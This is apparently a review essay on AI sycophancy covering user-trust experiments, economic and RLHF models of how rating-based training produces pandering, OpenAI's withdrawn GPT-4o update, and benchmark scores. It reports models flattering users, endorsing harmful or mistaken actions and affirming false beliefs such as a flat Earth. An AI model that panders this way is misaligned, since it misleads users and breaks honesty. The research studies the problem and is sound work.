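A user can reasonably trust an assistant more when it agrees with her, for the same reason that a newspaper reader can put more trust in a source that shares her opinion. For example, she might be 80 percent sure of her opinion and think an assistant is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or no better than a coin toss. She should then think it 60 percent likely to be reliable if it agrees with her and 34 percent likely if it disagrees.

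If she is thinking about bias instead, the result depends on which bias she suspects. If she believes that half of assistants always tell the truth and the other half always oppose people with her politics, an assistant that agrees with her must be truthful. But if she believes that the other half flatter everybody, an assistant that agrees with her is only 44 percent likely to be truthful, while one that disagrees is certain to be. A user who has heard that assistants flatter people, and who reasons like Morris's minister, should therefore trust an assistant more when it disagrees with her.

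She may also just enjoy hearing that she is right, which requires no inference at all.

### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

The clearest evidence that users judge a chatbot's bias by whether it agrees with them comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes each experiment. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation about gun control with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view, to question it, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted with it about cats and dogs.

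The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the chatbots that agreed or disagreed with participants in that experiment offered facts, while others only validated the participant or objected.

Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to talk to them more often. The partisans who watched the Beirut broadcasts had thought fairly balanced coverage was hostile. The chatbot users had better grounds for complaint, because the disagreeing chatbots were in fact biased against their views, but they overlooked the bias of the chatbots that agreed with them.

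Users can distrust a chatbot and still be influenced by it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by using a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or gave both sides. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less, but those who used it changed their opinions more in the discussion.

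### Advice about personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about users' own behaviour. They first tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and reported that these affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, though the figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

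The other test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post used, the forum had decided that the poster did. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. Readers said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

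Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a real quarrel they had had. The assistant either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were when it took their side.

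| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The two trust scales roughly match the two reputations in the economic models. The first measures whether participants see the assistant as capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. The second measures whether they see it as truthful, genuine and having integrity, but also as considerate and having goodwill. Agreement raised both by about the same amount. The simpler explanation is that participants liked the assistant and rated it higher on everything, though they may have drawn a separate conclusion about each set of traits.

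Another result counts against the idea that participants inferred a lack of bias from the assistant's agreement. After the conversation or the reply, they wrote a few sentences about their impressions. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, 7 percent of those who got agreement described the assistant as objective, fair or unbiased, as did 8 percent of those who were told they were wrong. The difference could easily be due to chance. This measure is crude because it misses anyone who thought the assistant was objective but didn't mention it. Still, the result makes sense for personal disputes. Users may suspect a technology company of having political views, but they have little reason to think its chatbot would favour the other person in a family argument.

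In one of the imagined disputes, agreement had a larger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective. Some participants in that experiment were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from a person trusted it more, especially its integrity, but the label didn't affect how much the reply changed participants' views of the dispute.

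The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral assistant. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have been punishing harshness more than rewarding agreement. Cheng and colleagues say that a neutral condition would have been hard to create, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

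### Why more flattery doesn't earn more trust

Later experiments compared agreeable assistants with ordinary ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The first had no special instructions. The second, which they call objective, was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. The third was mildly sycophantic, and the fourth was strongly sycophantic.

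In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers and argued for wrong ones. The objective assistant ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary assistant and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. On questions without pushback, all four assistants tested were about equally accurate.

Two hundred people then discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, they trusted the objective assistant 0.52 points less than the ordinary one, were 0.64 points less satisfied with it and found it 0.78 points less respectful. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference in trust was between about a quarter and three-quarters of a point. Neither sycophantic assistant did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these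 measures.

The participants weren't knowingly choosing the less accurate assistant, because the accuracy test used other questions and nobody can look up the right answer on a four-day week. The experiment also can't show whether they disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it, because the instructions changed both. The larger drop in respect may mean that the assistant's manner mattered, although the margins of error overlap.

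Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that extra flattery can even put users off. Their 1,500 participants made 30 kinds of decisions, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then sometimes talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. The gap was 59 points for a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

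Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again for a later decision, though the evidence for this is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, users trust an assistant more when it is ordinarily agreeable than when it argues with them, but making it even more agreeable doesn't increase their trust and may reduce it.

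### Whether users notice

Many users can't tell when an assistant is agreeing with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 students who were new to machine learning fix faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. When a student had a mistaken idea about the problem, one chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it. The chatbots otherwise behaved alike and had a similar tone. Students using the agreeing chatbot corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs.

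Even so, 71 percent noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated them equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. The correcting chatbot was polite and praised an idea before explaining what was wrong with it. This suggests that much of the distrust of disagreeing assistants in other experiments was a reaction to their manner. But the study had only 24 students, so it could easily have missed a difference in trust as small as the one Cheng and colleagues found.

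A single conversation gives the user little evidence of whether the assistant is pandering. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), chatbots are likely to respond approvingly whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter. Anyone who asked both questions would notice the problem, but most people ask only the one that matches their hunch.

Some users test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, written in the second half of 2025. One user proposed weak business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, and it praised them all. Others pretended to be someone else, reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or compared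 several chatbots. People who caught a chatbot contradicting itself to please them said they no longer relied on it.

These users reasoned much as Morris's minister would. Once they suspected that the chatbot agreed with everybody, they no longer took its agreement as a reason to trust it. But Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the posts don't show how common such users are.

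Users seem more likely to notice pandering when the flattery is obvious. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving vehicles, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. Noshin and colleagues cite evidence that agreement reduces trust when the assistant is also very friendly, because users then find it insincere or manipulative. An assistant that agrees with users without flattering them may therefore be more persuasive than one that also praises them.

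Other people notice the flattery but still want it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) studied LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or "too pro-me", while others valued the validation, often because they had nobody else to talk to. People in that position can enjoy agreement without taking it as evidence that they are right.

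### Are users surer of themselves afterwards?

Chatbots instructed to agree with people make them more certain. According to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Rathje and colleagues found that, compared with the control group, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot became 4.04 percentage points more certain of their political views, and their views became 2.68 points more extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

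Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeing chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain, and Iyer puts the drop in extremity at 2.28 points. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarizing the same research, say only that the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots sometimes shifted attitudes. An effect of about two points could easily show up in some comparisons and not in others.

The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Among chatbots that offered facts, those that agreed with people left them with more extreme views than those that disagreed. Among chatbots that offered no facts, there was no such difference. Validation instead explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. So an assistant could in principle be warm without selecting its facts to suit users.

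Ordinary assistants may even moderate people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they used the ordinary chatbot than when they decided without one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but didn't reverse it.

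The ordinary chatbot also made participants more confident in their decisions, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. On tasks with a right answer, it also made them more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Greater confidence after talking to an assistant is therefore not in itself a sign of harm. The chatbot took participants' side more often than not, but it still told them things they hadn't considered.

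These results don't contradict the large effects that Cheng and colleagues found. They compared an assistant that approved of the user with one that condemned her, so part of the gap may come from the condemning assistant making people less sure of themselves. Naveed and Fain saw signs of this in their study, where participants lost confidence in 14 percent of discussions with the objective assistant and 4 percent of those with the ordinary one.

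In a debate, the chatbot may change its position more than the user does. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, ran an experiment with 266 people on 50 controversial topics. Participants' opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted toward theirs, especially when it had personal information about them. A user who didn't know that chatbots tend to give way might think she had won the argument.

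### Accuracy, lack of bias or enjoyment

In politics, the evidence suggests that users trust assistants that agree with them because they infer that those assistants are unbiased. Users describe chatbots that disagree with them as biased and chatbots that agree as unbiased. In personal quarrels, their enjoyment of agreement seems to matter more. Agreement slightly improves nearly every rating of the assistant, including kindness and competence, but does not make users more likely to call it objective. Users may also infer that an assistant that agrees with them is more accurate, as they should under Bayes' rule, but no experiment has isolated that inference.

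The motives are hard to separate because most of the experiments varied the assistant's opinion and manner together, and covered subjects on which nobody could prove it wrong. A better experiment would use factual questions. Users would first give their own answer and say how sure they were. The assistant would then agree or disagree in the same polite tone, and be right equally often in both cases.

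It should also include an assistant that takes no position, to show whether agreement raises trust, disagreement lowers it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants in two of its studies, so this design is practical.

The researchers would then change one thing at a time and see what happened to the extra trust that the agreeing assistant enjoys.

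| Change | If users infer accuracy | If users infer lack of bias | If users enjoy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn the right answer before rating the assistant | The extra trust disappears | Some of it remains | Most of it remains |
| They hear that the assistant's maker favours their side | Little change | Disagreement now earns more trust | Little change |
| They choose an assistant for a paid quiz on an unrelated, uncontroversial subject | They choose the one that agreed | No preference | No preference, though they would choose it for a chat |

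The first change is the most informative about accuracy. In the example at the start of this section, a user who later learned the truth should think the assistant 64 percent likely to be reliable if it was right and 17 percent likely if it was wrong, whether or not it had agreed with her. If she still trusted the agreeing assistant more, she would be judging something besides its accuracy. The second change would show whether she was judging its bias.

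The paid quiz matters because choosing a bad assistant would cost the user money, unlike giving a rating. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to this kind of test when they offered participants the same chatbot for a later decision. Slightly fewer participants accepted when it was the more sycophantic version.

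## Does training on user ratings make AI assistants pander?

Training on user ratings can make an AI assistant pander, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that fit their beliefs. This doesn't always happen. In tests from August 2026, some leading models shifted their answers a good deal toward the user's beliefs, while one hardly shifted them at all in ordinary conversation.

The main method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted scores.

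In the economic models, the assistant corresponds to the adviser and the rater to the audience. The assistant's score is like the adviser's reputation, and checking an answer before scoring it is like feedback.

### A rater who is 70 percent sure

Suppose a rater is 70 percent sure that a higher minimum wage won't cost jobs (R) and 30 percent sure that it will (L). She thinks the assistant is honest and right 80 percent of the time, and she scores each answer by how likely it seems to be true. These are the minister's numbers from the first example, so an answer that agrees with her scores 0.90 and one that disagrees scores 0.63.

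Now suppose the assistant has no leaning of its own, and its evidence makes job losses 80 percent likely. If nobody checks its answers, it earns 0.27 more by telling her that jobs are safe. If somebody checks a share *q* of the answers, and a checked answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, honesty pays only if

0.8*q* + 0.63(1 − *q*) > 0.2*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above about 31 percent. An assistant that shared the rater's prior belief would think losses only 63 percent likely, and honesty would then pay only if people checked more than half of its answers.

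In some fields developers can check that many answers, because a computer can run code against tests or verify a mathematical proof. Nobody can check answers to most economic policy questions this way, so the example predicts more pandering on those questions.

An assistant can tailor its answer to a user's belief only if it can detect that belief. If half of raters leaned toward R and half leaned equally toward L, and the question gave no hint of which, either answer would earn 0.77 on average, so even rare checks would give the honest answer a higher average. But a user who asks "It won't really cost jobs, will it?" hints at what they believe. The assistant can then tailor its answer to that user, like the town official who speaks to each half of the town in private.

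### Raters who don't allow for slant

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, outlets misreport only part of their evidence, because readers expect some slant and trust agreeable reports less. A rater who takes every answer at face value doesn't limit the assistant in this way, because she keeps giving 0.90 to agreement however often the assistant agrees with her. Without checks, the assistant gets the highest ratings by telling her R every time, and more training moves it closer to doing that.

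The slant might persist even if the rater knew about it. If she knew that the assistant always said R, the answer would tell her nothing new, and she would score it 0.70, her prior belief that R is true. But she would score an answer of L that she believed was honest only 0.63, so R would still score higher. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers judge the outlet, and an unexpected report can be a sign that the outlet is perfectly informed. This rater judges each answer by itself, so an answer doesn't score higher for being unexpected.

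Her suspicion would help if her prior belief were weaker. If she were 60 percent sure of R, the assistant would misreport all of its evidence for L when she took its answers at face value, but only 36 percent of it when she allowed for the slant.

Real raters probably don't allow for slant very well. Thaler's receivers gave senders who were paid for ratings as much credit as senders who weren't. In the formal model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a user who reasons perfectly can still end up with false beliefs after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with her when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Telling users about the sycophancy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A chatbot that offers only true facts misleads users who know about the sycophancy more than one that makes things up.

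*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains how true facts can mislead. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory, and a user who takes those examples for a fair sample becomes more confident in the theory without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds.

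### Would a better-informed assistant pander less?

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant disappears as the outlet's evidence becomes nearly perfect. This would be reassuring if it also held for AI assistants, which are becoming more accurate. The table extends the example to an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, with the rater still 70 percent sure of R. The first two columns of figures assume that nobody checks the answers.

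| Assistant | Evidence for L misreported, rater allows for slant | Evidence for L misreported, rater takes answers at face value | Checks needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 99% accurate, and the rater knows it | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| 99% accurate, but the rater thinks 80% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

Greater accuracy nearly eliminates pandering if the rater knows how accurate the assistant is and allows for slant, but not if she takes answers at face value. In that case, agreement still scores slightly higher (0.996 against 0.977). Light training might not exploit so small a difference, but an assistant that earned the highest possible score would always agree. The more accurate the assistant, the more accuracy this would lose. If the rater's prior belief is right, constant agreement is correct 70 percent of the time, which is 10 points lower than an assistant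 with 80 percent accuracy could achieve and 29 points lower than one with 99 percent accuracy could.

Occasional checks solve most of the problem when the rater knows how accurate the assistant is. But a rater who knows much less than the assistant is likely to underestimate its accuracy, and she may also make mistakes when she checks. If she thinks the assistant is 80 percent accurate and 30 percent of her checks are wrong, honesty earns the assistant better ratings only if she checks at least 41 percent of the answers. That is more than she had to check for the less accurate assistant when her checks were perfect.

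### How a slight preference grows in training

The advisers in the economic models work out what their audience will think of them. An assistant can pander without doing this or wanting approval, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whatever the reason for the score. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophantic" because a sycophant flatters people to gain something, and they argue that language models have no such aims. They would call the models complacent and hold developers responsible for what they reward.

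Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealized version of RLHF, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β (beta) measures how strongly the developers push for reward. Their first theorem shows that training makes any behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the others.

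A small bias in the raters can have a large effect. Suppose that before training an assistant endorses a user's mistake 30 percent of the time, and that raters prefer an endorsement to a correction in 60 percent of comparisons. In the usual reward model, each unit of β then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5. The assistant endorses the mistake 39 percent of the time when β is 1 and 76 percent when β is 5. If it had started at 1 percent, it would reach only 7 percent when β is 5, so the same bias has much less effect on an assistant that almost always corrects the mistake before training.

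When β is small, the outcome depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that they do if raters favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds, and the reward model fits the raters' choices well enough. Log-odds give strong preferences extra weight, so a simple majority for agreement isn't enough. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 2 percent of the time in the tenth, they would choose agreement more than half the time overall, yet correcting answers would have the higher average reward.

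Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they produced 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the chosen answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured endorsement, and less often on the others.

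So on most of these questions the reward models gave truthful answers higher scores, and optimizing harder for reward made answers more honest. But the questions had known answers, which probably made it easier for a reward model to identify a good correction.

Testing a model after each stage of its training can also help find the source of agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested models with yes-or-no questions about 20 personal choices that have no right answer, such as what to call a cat. The test proposed each option in turn, so that a model's own taste cancelled out. Parikh tested intermediate versions from four openly published training processes, and in all four the later stages raised agreement with a preference the user had stated. The sharpest rise was in OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling it "I've settled on Luna" raised its agreement by 19 points before it trained on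 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points afterwards. This fits the theory, although comparing the versions doesn't show what in those pairs caused the rise.

### Choosing between two chatbots

Economists have also begun to model the rating of chatbots directly. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) describe a judge who sees answers from two chatbots and has to pick one. One chatbot knows the truth and the other knows nothing, but the judge can't tell which is which. Each chatbot aims only to be picked.

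Suppose the truth is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and the judge has a rough estimate that is off by at most 0.5. She can reject any answer more than 0.5 from her estimate. An ignorant chatbot that answers 0 passes half the time, while one that answers 1 passes a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin to choose between two passing answers, the ignorant chatbot would have a reason to give moderate answers, which is a form of pandering.

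The judge can remove that reason by choosing the more extreme answer whenever both pass. In her best equilibrium, she follows this rule, the informed chatbot tells the truth, and the ignorant one spreads its guesses evenly over the range. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she couldn't identify the informed chatbot more often even if she could commit to a more elaborate procedure beforehand. If extreme truths are rarer than moderate ones, or if she already trusts one chatbot more, the informed chatbot still tells the truth but the ignorant one panders.

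This is the most encouraging theoretical result about ratings, but it requires the rater to favour the less expected answer when she can't tell which is better. Real raters seem to do the opposite. According to Shapira and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and others found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. The rater in the model also knows that exactly one chatbot is informed. That isn't the case when developers ask people to compare two answers from the same assistant, because both answers come from the same source.

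### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after giving users' ratings more influence over the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the next day.

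The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It has since added such tests and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good.

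This is the clearest case of ratings contributing to pandering in a widely used product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The case also shows that training on ratings doesn't have to produce this much flattery, since the mix of rewards used to train earlier versions of GPT-4o had kept flattery under control.

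In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Under the economic models, this helps only if users find out in the meantime whether the advice was good, since a user who never learns that a chatbot misled her can stay satisfied for years.

Another weakness of the thumbs buttons is that the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes rewards favor sycophancy more than when someone else rates the answer, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that confirm it.

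### Warmth without ratings

Assistants can also learn to pander without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies.

The warm models gave wrong answers to questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad. In one example, a user who was feeling down said he thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathized and told him he was right.

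Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process itself did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

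Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and that models learn to do both together from human writing. Raters may strengthen the link by rewarding warmth over correctness. The models were all from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods now, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in current products.

### How much current models pander

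In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure how far a model's answer moves when the user's apparent belief changes. They wrote 349 claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers markedly more anxious and depressed, and had two AI models generate about 32 prompts per claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Other AI models then estimated the probability that the user and the assistant each appeared to assign to the claim.

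For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a straight line through these pairs of estimates, expressed as log-odds. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's belief makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the assistant's estimate moves about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds. If the user goes from undecided to 90 percent sure, an assistant with that score goes from 50 to 61 percent.

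They tested 18 models on two kinds of prompt. In conversational prompts, the user mostly wants an answer to a question. In instructional prompts, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. For example, a doctor says that a patient is in no serious danger and asks for a report supporting discharge. The table gives the scores of six leading models in August 2026.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
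|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models pandered more when given a task than in conversation. With GLM-5.2's scores, a user who went from undecided to 90 percent sure would move the assistant from 50 to 65 percent in conversation and to 82 percent in a task. Botas and colleagues counted only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered, so the increase isn't just ordinary obedience, such as writing one side of a school debate. An assistant can do the task and still correct the user's mistake. When a user asked for a health sign containing an exaggerated figure, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

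The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It hardly changed when Botas and colleagues used different AI judges, whose estimates also matched people's fairly well (correlations of 0.77 for answers and 0.83 for prompts). But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one of the two AI models than on prompts written by the other. A score of +1 therefore doesn't mean Claude Fable 5 never panders. The test also used single English prompts, so it can't show whether a model gives way during a long argument.

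In Parikh's test of 106 models, agreement depended heavily on the wording of the question. The models answered yes to questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time. The figure fell to 41 percent for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68 percent when "maybe?" replaced "right?". Newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones. But when the user said that she had settled on Luna and then asked, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

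Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their decision experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found that newer models' replies weren't noticeably more or less sycophantic than older ones'. If ratings always pushed assistants toward more agreement, the newer models should have been more sycophantic. Developers may be correcting for that pressure, or users may already be getting as much agreement as they like.

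These studies measure different things under the name "sycophancy". In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found five ways of measuring it, including giving the model a description of the user and asking it "Are you sure?" None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic. This omission is a bigger problem for claims that users feel flattered than for tests of whether answers track beliefs.

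### When agreeing with the user is reasonable

An assistant should sometimes change its answer because of what a user says. Suppose its evidence makes job losses 80 percent likely, and a user who is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, for reasons independent of that evidence, says that jobs are safe. The assistant should then lower its estimate of losses to 63 percent. It would be pandering to tell her that jobs are probably safe, or to lower the estimate again each time she repeats herself.

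Telling the two apart is hard when nobody knows how much evidence the user's opinion provides. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as central to research on sycophancy. Botas and colleagues deal with it by choosing claims on which users are unlikely to have information the model lacks, and by dropping prompts that contain new evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a reply as sycophantic only if the user revealed a belief or wish, the reply moved toward it, and the reply became less truthful or less careful as a result. Under this test, warmth alone is not sycophantic, and neither is changing an answer in response to good evidence.

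In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) go further and argue that much of what looks like pandering is a general tendency to accept whatever appears in the prompt. They gave four leading models factual questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim when the user made it, but did so far more often when it appeared to come from an expert or a reference work. When a user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, the models mostly gave the source's answer.

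The models also gave way to the user about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private examiner to see the answer. A person who was flattering the user would have stopped when the user couldn't hear. But training on user ratings could still be the cause, because if it has made agreement a habit, the assistant will agree whoever is listening. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user still had some special influence.

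### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to tell an assistant not to pander, which made Naveed and Fain's objective assistant much more accurate under pressure than the ordinary one. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that telling models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The two effects were closely related across the models and instructions tested, with a correlation of 0.87 among the leading models. When the researchers removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in two smaller models, the models gave way to users less often and kept most of their other abilities, but also rejected more good corrections.

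The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. That makes Opus 5 look much better, but half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A good adviser would often follow the reliable source and rarely follow the user's unsupported guess, and neither model did both. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with rigid beliefs could get a good Pander Score.

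Developers can also correct the reward itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such endorsements:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(*A* / *C*))

Here *A* is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers that agree with the user, and *C* is the same average among answers that correct her. In the earlier example, where raters chose endorsements 60 percent of the time, the penalty would be 0.41 and the assistant would keep endorsing the mistake 30 percent of the time. They prove that any other correction that prevents the increase changes the trained assistant at least as much.

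The penalty doesn't remove agreement that existed before training. To apply it, developers need to know which of the users' beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer endorses them, including through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained an assistant this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers.

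The economic models support checking more answers as the remedy. This avoids the stubbornness problem because it rewards an assistant for accepting good corrections as well as rejecting bad ones. It works best where a test or proof can settle the matter. Elsewhere, developers can replace some user ratings with written rules or the judgements of other AI models, but these can have their own biases.

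Developers can misjudge any remedy if they test it too narrowly. Parikh found that GPT-5.6 Luna was 28 points less likely to agree when a user added "right?" to her preferred option, but 48 points more likely to agree when she said she had settled on it. A developer who tested only the first wording would have concluded that the model no longer pandered.

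## Can trying to look politically neutral make an AI assistant less accurate?

Trying to look politically neutral can in theory make an AI assistant less accurate, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether training one to be neutral changes its answers to settled factual questions. The closest evidence shows that pressure to be balanced can make assistants hedge more and be less helpful.

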